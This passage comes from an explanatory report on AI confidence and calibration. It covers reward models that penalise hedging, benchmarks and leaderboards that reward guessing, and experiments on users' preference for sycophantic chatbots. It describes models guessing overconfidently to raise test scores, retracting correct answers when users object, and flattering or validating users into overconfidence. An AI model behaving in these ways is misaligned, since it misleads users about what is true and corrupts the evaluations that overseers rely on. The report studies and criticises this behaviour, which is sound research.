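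The table gives calibration error, in percentage points, for Llama3-8B when it reasoned step by step.

| Questions | Before preference training | Ordinary preference training | Retrained reward model | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 44 | 26 | 19 | 15 |
| Science exams | 9 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Common sense | 19 | 18 | 16 | 12 |
| Common misconceptions | 44 | 47 | 43 | 33 |
| Counting objects | 45 | 37 | 29 | 25 |
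| Professional knowledge | 46 | 43 | 43 | 38 |

Training with the retrained reward model gave lower calibration error than ordinary preference training in 23 of 24 comparisons, and training with the adjusted score did so in all 24. Accuracy and results on two benchmarks of chat quality changed little. On one benchmark, Llama scored 8.00 out of 10 after ordinary training, 8.05 with the retrained reward model and 7.87 with the adjusted score.

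The corrected models were still badly overconfident on hard questions. Their confidence remained a poor guide to which answers were right, and in some tests became a worse one. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from lower confidence overall, which helps calibration but doesn't help users decide which answers to check.

The adjusted score also has a theoretical weakness. It changes linearly with stated confidence, so an assistant does best by claiming 100% when it expects an above-average score and 0% when it expects a below-average one. The scoring rule described in the first section has the same flaw. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) cites several research teams that have instead built measures of calibration, such as the Brier score, into the reward.

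A simple version would give one point for a right answer and subtract the squared-error penalty. An assistant that is right with probability p and states confidence q then has an expected score of p² − (q − p)². As under Brier's score, it does best by stating its real confidence. Its expected score also rises with accuracy, so it has no reason to give bad answers with honest low confidence. But this reward requires someone to know whether each answer is right, which is easy for arithmetic and much harder for advice about a career or a difficult relative.

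Fein and colleagues measured the average difference in the reward model's internal activity between hedged and unhedged versions of the same answers, then removed that component before the model produced a score. This nearly eliminated the penalty for hedging a right answer, as the earlier table shows. Average accuracy on a broad test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

A similar correction for labels of low, medium and high confidence was less reliable. At full strength, it raised the correlation between confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one reward model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. Half strength left the second model's correlation at 0.35. Correcting too strongly can therefore remove useful information about confidence along with the bias. Fein and colleagues did not train assistants with the corrected reward models, so the effect on assistants' answers is unknown.

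Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the losing answer was deliberately vague. After reward models were trained on these pairs, their rate of disagreement with the human judges about vagueness fell by 23 percentage points, and their general performance barely changed.

### Training an assistant to report its own doubts

An assistant can give an answer with high stated confidence and then give a different one when asked again. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a small Llama model answered that Joseph Urban was born in Zara, with a stated confidence of 98%. Its answers in repeated attempts included Vienna (the right answer), Budapest, Ljubljana, Potsdam and several other places, usually with stated confidence above 90%. The researchers estimated its internal confidence in Zara at 15%, based on how often its answers agreed.

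They rewarded models mainly for stating confidence that matched their internal confidence, and less for accuracy, calibration and correct formatting. The method also gave extra weight to good answers when the model had accurately predicted how well its stated and internal confidence would match. A second language model then turned the numerical confidence into hedges suited to the reader.

On a scale where 1 means stated confidence perfectly matches internal confidence, Llama3.1-8B improved from 0.60 to 0.84 and Qwen3-8B from 0.54 to 0.83, averaged over ten sets of questions. Without the extra weight for self-prediction, they scored 0.77 and 0.51. Accuracy rose from 31% to 41% for Llama and from 55% to 57% for Qwen. GPT-5 answered 69% of the questions correctly but scored only 0.61 on the confidence scale, even with a prompt designed to draw out honest doubt, so greater ability evidently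 doesn't guarantee more faithful reports of doubt.

An assistant can report its confidence faithfully and still be wrong. If it gives the same false answer every time, its internal confidence is high, so it sounds sure. The method helps most with answers that vary between attempts, and less with mistakes that a model has learned thoroughly.

Human judges preferred the resulting wording to that of an earlier hedging method 98% of the time for variety, 98% for naturalness, 95% for helpfulness and 96% for suitability to the context. Liu and colleagues found that the earlier method repeated the same hedges and sentence patterns, especially in long answers. But the judges only compared hedged answers with each other. They might still have preferred an unhedged answer, as the raters in the invented example did 60% of the time.

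## How tests and rankings reward guessing

Developers quote test scores when they launch a model, journalists repeat them, and buyers who can't try many models use them to make a shortlist. Customer demand therefore rewards higher scores, whether or not the assistant has become more useful. Many well-known tests give no credit for "I don't know", so one way to raise a score is to train a model to guess.

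### An exam with no penalty for errors

*Why language models hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam. Suppose a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or a blank earns nothing. A student whose best guess has probability p of being right expects p points from guessing and none from leaving a blank, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. A model that picks a stranger's birthday at random will be right about once in 365 attempts, and over thousands of such questions it will outscore a model that answers "I don't know".

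Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Multiple-choice tests especially reward guessing. MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, has ten options per question, so random guessing would score 10% on average.

Kalai and colleagues trace models' initial lack of knowledge to the text-prediction stage of training, rather than to test scoring. They prove that a model that often fails at the simpler task of judging whether a given answer is valid must also make errors when it writes answers. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model fresh from this stage should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" in these cases, but tests that count that response as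 a failure give developers a reason not to.

This argument applies much less to hedging than to abstaining. A grader who checks only the answer gives "I think it was 1912, but I'm not sure" the same mark as "1912". Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, requires a confidence percentage with each answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, includes a refined version of the exam in its overall ranking but counts only the share of right answers, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A model could therefore claim 100% confidence in every answer without lowering its score.

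Such tests therefore encourage wrong answers more directly than they encourage an assured tone. Test designers may mark answers simply right or wrong because that is easy to do and to understand, and the incentive to guess would be the same even if every user preferred honest doubt.

### How large a penalty makes abstaining worthwhile

Now suppose that a wrong answer costs L points, while a right answer still earns one and a blank earns nothing. Answering has an expected score of

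p − (1 − p)L.

If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points, and abstaining earns 0, answering has a positive expected score only when the probability p of being right is greater than t = L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 1, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. With no penalty, the threshold is zero, so any guess with some chance of being right raises the expected score.

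Kalai and colleagues propose that a test's instructions state the confidence threshold for answering. Testers could then check whether a model answers more selectively as the threshold rises. This method is less demanding than Brier's score because the model only has to determine whether its confidence is above or below the threshold. If the threshold is 75%, a model should answer whether it is 76% or 99% sure. Testers can therefore use the method with ordinary answers that contain no percentages.

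They would add these penalties to the tests that developers already compete on. A separate test of honesty might do little good if a cautious model still scored lower on all the others.

*Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the paper, compares two of the company's small models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| Result on SimpleQA | o4-mini | GPT-5 mini, with reasoning |
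|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |

A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead of GPT-5 mini, although o4-mini gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. With a penalty of L points per wrong answer, o4-mini scores 24 − 75L and GPT-5 mini scores 22 − 26L, so the more cautious GPT-5 mini leads once L is above about 0.04. With a penalty of 1 point, they score −51 and −4, while a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would score 0.

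The comparison shows how much a scoring rule can hide, but it doesn't isolate the effect of caution, because GPT-5 mini was a newer model that differed in other ways. Both models are long out of date.

### A test that penalises wrong answers

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that subtracts points for errors. Artificial Analysis argues in the launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), that scoring without penalties gives "models (and the labs training them)" an incentive to attempt every question. The original test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health, business and software. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, present the test as a guide for people choosing a model for work in a particular field.

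The test reports three numbers. Accuracy, A, is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The hallucination rate, H, is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining or answering in part. The net score combines them:

net score = A − H × (1 − A).

H × (1 − A) is the share of all questions answered wrongly, so the net score is the share answered correctly minus the share answered wrongly. This is the scoring rule of the exam above with a penalty of 1. The score is multiplied by 100, so it ranges from −100 to 100, and a model that always abstains scores zero.

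Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for a revised version of the test, listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model in early November 2026, at 68%. Its net score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% of questions wrongly, or 69% of those it didn't get right. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, despite being less accurate. That score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that it answered about 59% of questions correctly and only about 5% wrongly.

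Fable 5.1 gave about three right answers for every wrong one, so its hallucination rate of 69% doesn't mean that 69% of its answers were false. The rate also doesn't reflect everyday use, because the questions are deliberately difficult and models have to answer them without tools such as web search.

The gap between the two models' scores depends on how heavily errors are penalized. The table below recalculates the scores with other penalties, using the rounded figures on the results page.

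| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer only if surer than | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 68 | 59 |
| 1 | 50% | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 75% | about 2 | about 45 |
| 9 | 90% | about −130 | about 18 |

The first row may be appropriate for someone settling a pub argument, and Fable 5.1 is the better choice there. But if a person loses three times as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one, Fable 5.1's answers are worth about as much to them as no answers. The recalculation assumes that the models would have answered the same questions whatever the penalty, but both might have abstained more often if the instructions had announced a heavier one.

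The hallucination rate is a poor guide on its own. The lowest in November was 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model. Argon wasn't among the top three by net score, so its score was at most 46 and its accuracy at most about 48%. It must have left roughly half the questions without a full answer. In September, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. OpenAI notes in its summary that it can be easier for a small model to recognize its limits. A model with no Māori can simply say so, while one with a little has to judge each answer.

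### What the overall ranking rewards

Many buyers will look only at a company's headline ranking. Artificial Analysis added the AA-Omniscience test to its overall Intelligence Index in January 2026. In the version current in November, accuracy on the test makes up 10% of the index, and 100% minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. Guessing helps a model's score less than this two-to-one weighting of knowledge over caution suggests.

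A model with Gemini 4 Carbon's results on the 3,000 questions of the revised test would lower its index score if it guessed on 100 questions it would otherwise have left blank and got half of them right. Its accuracy would rise by 1.7 percentage points, adding 0.17 points to the index, but its hallucination rate would rise from 11% to nearly 16%, subtracting 0.23. It would break even only if about 60% of the guesses were right. Errors lower the score this much because the hallucination rate is the number of errors divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right, which is small for an accurate model.

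Calculated this way, a model's hallucination rate rises when the model replaces a blank with a right answer, because its errors become a larger share of the questions it hasn't got right. For a model with Fable 5.1's results, the loss from the higher rate roughly cancels the gain in accuracy. Ranking models by the net score alone would avoid this problem.

The rest of the index does less to encourage abstaining. The refined version of Humanity's Last Exam has a 10% weight and no penalty for errors, so a developer who wants the highest overall score should train a model to guess on that test and be selective on the other. In a separate ranking, *Decision Index v2.1*, Artificial Analysis has begun offering models an explicit option to decline multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

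### Whether models now abstain more

The leading net score on AA-Omniscience rose quickly in the test's first year.

| Date | Leading model | Net score | Highest accuracy of any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-November 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 4.8 | about 40% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 13 | 54% |
| Spring 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 33 | 57% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 44 | 67% |
| Early November 2026, revised questions | Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | 68% |

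At the start, only four of the 40 models tested had a positive score, meaning they gave more right answers than wrong ones, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 3 Pro led because its accuracy was 14 points above the previous best. It was not cautious, however, and *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives its hallucination rate as 88%.

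A model's net score rises when it knows more, so a higher score doesn't prove that models have learned to abstain. Claude 4.1 Opus had a hallucination rate of 48% and, by the formula, an accuracy of about 36%. A model with the same hallucination rate and an accuracy of 67% would have a net score of 51, well above the leading score in September. The change in each company's hallucination rates is better evidence. Where Artificial Analysis didn't list a rate among its top results, the next table gives a value or limit calculated from the figures it did list.

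| Developer | Earlier model | Hallucination rate | Later model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | about 86% | GPT-6 Astra | below 65% |
| xAI | Grok 4 | about 59–67% | Grok 4.20 | 17% |
| Anthropic | Claude 4.1 Opus | 48% | Claude Fable 5.1 | about 69% |

Google's change is the clearest. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page for spring 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 33 but was no more accurate than Gemini 3 Pro, whose accuracy the page then put at 56%. Its gain must have come almost entirely from giving fewer wrong answers rather than from greater knowledge, and its hallucination rate was no more than about 55%.

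Anthropic's models moved in the opposite direction. When the test launched, they had the three lowest hallucination rates, and Artificial Analysis attributed the company's lead to this. Fable 5.1 guesses on a larger share of the questions it can't answer correctly than Claude 4.1 Opus did, but it gives fewer wrong answers overall, on about 22% of questions compared with 31%, because it knows so much more. The questions it still gets wrong may also be ones where a false answer looks especially plausible.

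Artificial Analysis changed the questions in October 2026, removing those that had become too easy, and warns that scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable. The change probably doesn't explain Gemini 4 Carbon's lead, because most models scored lower on the revised test and Fable 5.1's score rose only slightly, from 43 to 46.

It is harder to say whether the test caused any of these changes. Google's rate fell after the test appeared and was added to the overall index, which is consistent with the test having had an effect. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out months later and was the most accurate model of its time, guessed nearly as often as Gemini 3 Pro had. Developers also had other reasons to reduce wrong answers, including customer complaints and the risk that a single invented fact would spoil a long task that a model was doing on its own.

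Some evidence suggests that caution now helps AI companies commercially. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes the model's gains to "lower hallucinations" and better performance as an agent. Argon scored 53 on the index, 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The hallucination rate has a 5% weight, so it can directly account for at most five of those points. But Argon tied with GPT-6 Astra and beat another OpenAI model by one point, so a few points can decide which company can claim first place.

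Four weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) listed AA-Omniscience among the four tests on which Carbon had the best score. The headline of Martindale's news report, *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), called Carbon the model "least likely to hallucinate", although Argon's hallucination rate was lower. A low rate of invented answers is evidently now a selling point. Google was still limiting both models to selected users when Artificial Analysis published its results, so these launches are weak evidence of what ordinary customers prefer.

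AA-Omniscience also measures only part of calibration. A model can learn when to decline a short factual question and still sound too sure in a long answer about a contract or a rash. Graders classify each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted, so saying "probably" before a doubtful answer doesn't raise the score. An assistant could score very well by declining most of the questions it would get wrong and answering the rest with complete certainty.

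### Rankings built on votes

Some rankings use people's votes instead of an answer key. LMArena, now called Arena.ai, shows users two anonymous answers to their own question and asks which is better. It turns the votes into scores with the same kind of formula that reward models use. The scores therefore directly reflect users' preferences, including any preference for confident answers.

Voters can reward accuracy only if they notice it, but they often don't know the answer to the question they asked, and they usually vote within moments of reading the responses. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, people rated invented answers well above abstentions, which suggests that an honest "I don't know" would lose most of these contests. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied how assertively a model worded its answers and found that assertive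 wording distorted people's judgements of how many factual errors the answers contained.

Yet the rankings don't simply favour models that guess. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports that GPT-5.5 came only seventh in Arena.ai's text ranking in late April 2026, while Claude Opus models held the top places in most categories. GPT-5.5 gave more correct answers than its rivals and admitted ignorance less often, so it should have ranked higher if voters strongly rewarded either quality. But this is one model, and it may have lost votes for reasons unrelated to confidence, such as its tone, formatting or length. Few everyday requests resemble AA-Omniscience questions, so guessing at obscure facts may seldom affect a vote.

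Developers tune models for votes. In April 2025, Meta advertised a second-place LMArena ranking for its Llama 4 Maverick model, but the ranked version was an experimental one adapted for conversation, different from the one Meta released. LMArena responded that Meta should have made this clearer.

The operators of the ranking try to separate style from substance statistically. Their 2024 analysis, *Does Style Matter?*, added measures of style to the scoring formula: the length of each answer and its number of headings, lists and bold phrases. If x is the amount of some feature in an answer, the formula becomes

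P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(sA − sB + b(xA − xB)))).

The votes determine both b, the advantage the feature brings, and s, each model's score after allowing for it. Suppose one model beats another 60% of the time, which is a score gap of 0.41, and its longer answers contribute 0.25 to that gap. Subtracting 0.25 leaves a corrected gap of 0.16, so we would expect the model to win only about 54% of the time if the answers were equally long. In the actual analysis, length mattered far more than the other features, and the correction moved several models up or down the ranking.

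None of those features measures certainty. Steyvers and colleagues found that making an answer longer raises people's confidence in it, so the correction may remove some of the benefit of sounding sure. But if voters prefer "It is" to "It's probably" in answers of equal length and format, the corrected score will still include that preference as if it were quality.

Adding a count of hedges to the formula would be easy but could create a new bias. Better models may hedge less because they have less to be unsure about, and a correction that treated all their confidence as style would unfairly lower their scores. To identify justified confidence, the operators would need to know which answers were right, and nobody has checked the answers to most of the questions people ask on such a site.

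## Whether users prefer assistants that agree with them

People may vote for an answer because it agrees with them, rather than because it is correct or sounds confident. Sycophantic agreement can accompany either too much confidence or too little. If a man says he was right to stop speaking to his brother, and an assistant endorses that doubtful view, he becomes too certain of it. If the assistant correctly tells him that a medicine interacts with grapefruit juice, then apologises and retracts the warning because he objects, it has shown too little confidence in its answer.

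A finding that users like agreement doesn't show that they dislike honest uncertainty. It is relevant to that question only if they like agreement because it makes them feel more certain, or if they rate an assistant lower for leaving them in doubt.

### How agreement makes users too certain

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows mathematically that agreement can mislead even a perfectly logical user. In an invented example, a user is trying to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. She thinks two rules are equally likely: "even numbers going up by two", which allows 50 different triples, and "any three even numbers", which allows 5,000. She tells an assistant that she favours the narrow rule and asks for another example, and it offers 8, 10, 12.

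If the assistant had picked at random from everything the true rule allows, this triple would be 100 times as likely under the narrow rule as under the broad one, and her confidence in the narrow rule should rise from 50% to 99%. But the assistant picked an example to fit her guess, and would have done so whichever rule was true, so she has learned nothing. A user who guessed the broad rule would get examples that fit it and would probably become sure of it. Individual users grow more certain, but Batista and Griffiths prove that belief in each rule, averaged over many such users, stays where it started, so as a group they get no closer to the truth.

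Batista and Griffiths then gave a similar puzzle to 557 people. Participants saw the triple 2, 4, 6 and two more triples from an AI, and each time they guessed the rule and stated their confidence in the guess. The true rule was that all three numbers had to be even. Of the people who saw random examples, 29.5% found the rule, compared with only 5.9% of those who used an unmodified version of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and 8.4% of those who used a version told to confirm their guesses. The unmodified model also raised people's confidence about as much as deliberate sycophancy did. With a version told to praise people's thinking, but not told which examples to give, 11.8% found the rule, so flattery may do less harm here than one-sided examples.

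The AI in this experiment made people overconfident without claiming to be sure of anything, so a test of its stated confidence would not have detected this effect.

### How far an assistant should give way

An assistant should become less confident when a user objects, because users presumably object more often to wrong answers than to right ones. Suppose an assistant answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and users object to 10% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. They then object to eight right answers and eight wrong ones, so an objection should lower the assistant's confidence from 80% to 50%. It should then check its answer or say it is no longer sure. If it always adopts the user's view, it gives up eight right answers and corrects at most eight wrong ones.

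Models vary widely in how readily they give way to users. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test in which users repeated the same false statement throughout a conversation. Depending on the model, between 0.08% and 12.3% of responses affirmed the statement, and some models switched back and forth. In an earlier study cited by Batista and Griffiths, models changed a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7% of cases after a user disagreed.

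*Technological folie à deux*, a paper on chatbots and mental health, suggests that a chatbot's expressed confidence may depend less on accuracy than on its bias towards consistency with its earlier answers and its tendency to overcorrect when users respond. The same assistant could therefore be overconfident until a user objects and underconfident afterwards. If users reward it for giving way, their demand for agreement discourages confident answers when they are wrong.

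### Personal conflicts and politics

Some of the clearest evidence that people like agreement comes from experiments about personal disputes. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute where members of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI for eight rounds.

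After the live conversations, people whose AI took their side rated themselves about one point (25%) higher on a seven-point scale of how right they had been. They were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they trusted the AI more and rated their likelihood of returning to it 13% higher. Across the three experiments, people rated the quality of agreeing replies 9% to 15% higher than that of critical ones.

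These results show that agreement can raise both users' certainty and their approval, but not that the certainty causes the approval. The critical AI also gave a definite opinion, but for the other side, so participants' ratings reveal little about how they would respond to a hedged answer. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral version, partly because people often read neutral replies as tacit approval.

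Participants described models that agreed with them as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the earlier break-even calculation, endorsing a bad decision may therefore be an error that the user has almost no chance of noticing, though someone who isn't the customer, such as a friend or former spouse, might notice it.

People also like chatbots that agree with their politics. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, a preprint by Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), reports three experiments with 3,285 people. According to Hedrih's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (2026), the first concerned gun control, and the second added abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Some participants talked to a chatbot told to validate their view, others talked to one told to question it, and a control group talked about cats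 and dogs.

Participants consistently preferred chatbots that agreed with them to those that disagreed. Brief conversations with agreeing chatbots made participants' attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeing chatbots had the opposite effects. Participants considered the agreeing chatbots unbiased and the disagreeing ones highly biased.

The third experiment tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Some chatbots gave facts supporting one side of the issue, while others only agreed or disagreed. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in how extreme and certain people's views became, while validation accounted for how much they enjoyed the conversation. This weakens the case that people like sycophancy because it makes them more certain. It also suggests that a company could keep much of what people enjoy, such as having their point of view acknowledged,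 while giving them evidence from both sides.

### Three weeks with an agreeing assistant

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested whether people tire of an assistant that always takes their side. They assigned 1,364 Americans to an agreeing, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Participants with an AI had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. All three versions used the same model and had identical instructions on tone.

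People who used the agreeing version felt more understood than people who used the neutral one, and this feeling grew over the three weeks. They also found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from the assistant as from close friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 on a seven-point scale, against 5.70 in the neutral group).

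Agreement appealed to users for weeks, but it didn't make them measurably more certain of their views than people with the neutral AI. In a separate study of single conversations, 391 people gave the agreeing AI higher ratings for providing confidence and clarity about what to do next. The gain in certainty may be short-lived, or it may depend on how researchers measure it, since the two studies asked different questions.

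Another 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three versions, without labels, and chose one to continue with. The agreeing AI was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging AI more often praised its objectivity.

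This is good evidence that many people prefer agreement to neutrality, because tone cannot easily explain the choice. But the neutral AI was unusual. Language models tend to agree by default, so Ibrahim and colleagues used a second processing step to remove validating language from its replies. People who rejected it might have been content with an ordinary assistant.

### An accurate persona with low ratings

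Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, created four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, including a default assistant with no special instructions. They told the "objective" persona to judge claims on their merits and keep its position unless the user gave a good reason to change. They told the "soft" and "hard" sycophantic personas to be supportive, and the hard one to agree even at the expense of accuracy.

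All four scored between 53% and 54.4% on a general-knowledge test with no user pressure. They differed on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, when a simulated user kept arguing for an incorrect or alternative answer.

| Persona | Final accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% |
| Default | 59.6% |
| Soft sycophantic | 44.7% |
| Hard sycophantic | 8.7% |

This test penalizes assistants that give in to wrong objections, but an assistant that ignored every objection would keep all its right answers. The scores therefore measure resistance to bad arguments. A test of calibration would also need cases where the user is right.

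In the first of two studies with real users, 200 people discussed stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. On average, they rated the objective persona lower than the default for satisfaction (3.76 versus 4.41 out of 5) and trust (3.73 versus 4.26). They also found it less respectful than each of the other personas, although it had instructions to be respectful.

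Neither sycophantic persona scored reliably higher than the default on any of these measures. The study had only about 50 people per persona, so it could have missed a modest advantage, but it found no evidence that extra sycophancy would draw customers away from an ordinary assistant.

People became less confident in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona, against 3.6% with the default, though the difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested. They may have disliked the objective persona because it left them in doubt, but they may equally have disliked being contradicted or the way it contradicted them.

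Naveed and Fain varied tone and agreement together, so their results can't separate the effects of the two. Other experiments suggest that tone only partly explains users' preferences. Cheng and colleagues found that a warm, human-like style had little effect on how people rated a reply, and Ibrahim and colleagues' participants favoured agreement when the instructions on tone were the same.

Users also had no way to benefit from the objective persona's greater accuracy, because Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks. Users could not look up, for example, whether a four-day week should become standard. In the second study, 198 people wrote two emails, such as a complaint about receiving the wrong headphones, and revised them with advice from one persona. People with the objective persona added about 15 words on average, compared with about nine for the default, but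 the quality of the final emails did not differ reliably, so these users had little benefit to reward.

A third group of users reacted similarly in an experiment by Hall and Hart, which Lee (2026) describes in the Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*. The 438 participants discussed a relationship problem with a validating, challenging or ordinary chatbot. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again, but those who talked to the challenging one felt they learned more. The ordinary chatbot had almost the same effects as the validating one.

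### Extra agreement that users did not want

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the most extensive evidence against a growing demand for agreement. About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as estimating a tax bill, dividing money with a stranger and investing in shares. They read about each decision, said which way they were leaning, and then either decided alone or first talked to one of two chatbots for a few minutes. Conlon and Schwardmann designed the baseline chatbot to resemble products such as ChatGPT. They gave the other chatbot the same instructions plus one more, to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons.

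Both chatbots were sycophantic. The baseline chatbot supported the user's leaning in 62% of the arguments it raised, and the extra instruction increased this to 77%. The instruction also made the chatbot more agreeable and flattering on all 30 decisions.

Conlon and Schwardmann found that talking to the baseline chatbot brought people's choices closer together. Of the 249 researchers they asked to predict the result, 82.3% had expected the conversations to push people further in the direction they already favoured. Without AI, the gap between the average choices of people leaning in opposite directions was 1.03 standard deviations. After a conversation with the baseline chatbot, it was about 0.81, because even a somewhat one-sided adviser mentioned considerations that people had overlooked. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was about 1.00, which is not reliably different from the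 gap without AI.

On questions with a correct answer, the baseline chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations and increased their certainty by 0.14. Because people also became more accurate, their added certainty was not necessarily overconfidence. The more sycophantic chatbot increased certainty further but reduced errors less, though the difference in errors was not always statistically significant. The extra agreement therefore seems to have moved users towards overconfidence.

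Participants did not favor chatbots that agreed with them. After each conversation, they rated how useful and enjoyable it had been on five-point scales and said whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later task.

| Measure | Average | Effect of extra sycophancy | Effect of GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 3.52 | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment | 3.51 | −0.03 | +0.12 |
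| Wanted the same chatbot again | 65% | −1.5 points | about +5.5 points |

Extra sycophancy reduced approval and reuse only slightly, and the effect on reuse is only marginally significant (p < 0.10). But Conlon and Schwardmann had about 5,000 conversations with each chatbot, enough to detect even a small advantage from sycophancy, and they found none. Using a newer model raised approval far more than extra sycophancy lowered it, so a company that wanted repeat customers would have done better to upgrade the model than to add flattery.

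Participants had a weak incentive to answer the reuse question honestly, because Conlon and Schwardmann put one such choice into effect for 1% of them. They chose between "this chatbot" and an unspecified different one, without paying for either. Their choice is still closer to a purchase than a satisfaction rating would be.

Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that people seek AI advice mainly when it is most likely to entrench their views. Participants were more likely to want the chatbot for complex decisions and for decisions with a correct answer, and less likely to want it for moral decisions. Those who used AI at least weekly moved away from their initial leaning more than other participants did, which does not support the idea that regular users are easier to mislead.

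### Agreement across 54 models

If competition were pushing models to agree with users more and more, newer models should be more sycophantic than older ones. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the 60 opening messages from their experiment, one for each way a user could lean on each decision, to 54 other models from eight companies. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to identify the arguments for and against the user's leaning in each first reply.

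Every model gave more supporting arguments than opposing ones. About 65% of the models were less one-sided than the experiment's baseline chatbot, and all were less one-sided than the more sycophantic version. The first few models compared were moderately less sycophantic than later ones, but from 2024 onwards sycophancy rose only slightly, and the rise could easily be chance (p = 0.136). If that trend were real and continued, models would take about ten years to match the more sycophantic chatbot. Measures of flattery and overt agreement showed no reliable trend either.

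The comparison may miss differences that companies create with their own product instructions, because all the models received the same research prompt, which asked for a friendly conversation and short replies. It covers only first replies, so it doesn't show how a model behaves after a user has complained for an hour. The average weights every model equally, so it doesn't reflect what most people use.

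Companies can make their assistants agree less. Lee reports a simulation at Georgia Tech in which a single instruction not to simply agree cut responses that went along with delusions by 73.8%. All 54 models are still moderately sycophantic, so companies may have settled on a level that customers like. The models may also share the same bias because companies train them in similar ways.

### Why the experiments disagree

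Most of the apparent conflict comes from what each experiment compared.

| Study | Subject | Comparison | What people preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Personal conflicts | Agreeing or critical | Agreeing |
| Rathje and colleagues | Politics | Agreeing or disagreeing | Agreeing |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Personal advice | Agreeing, neutral or challenging | Agreeing, for a majority |
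| Hall and Hart, as described by Lee | Relationships | Validating or ordinary | Little difference |
| Naveed and Fain | Public policy | Extra sycophantic or ordinary | No reliable difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | 30 decisions | Extra sycophantic or ordinary | Ordinary, slightly |

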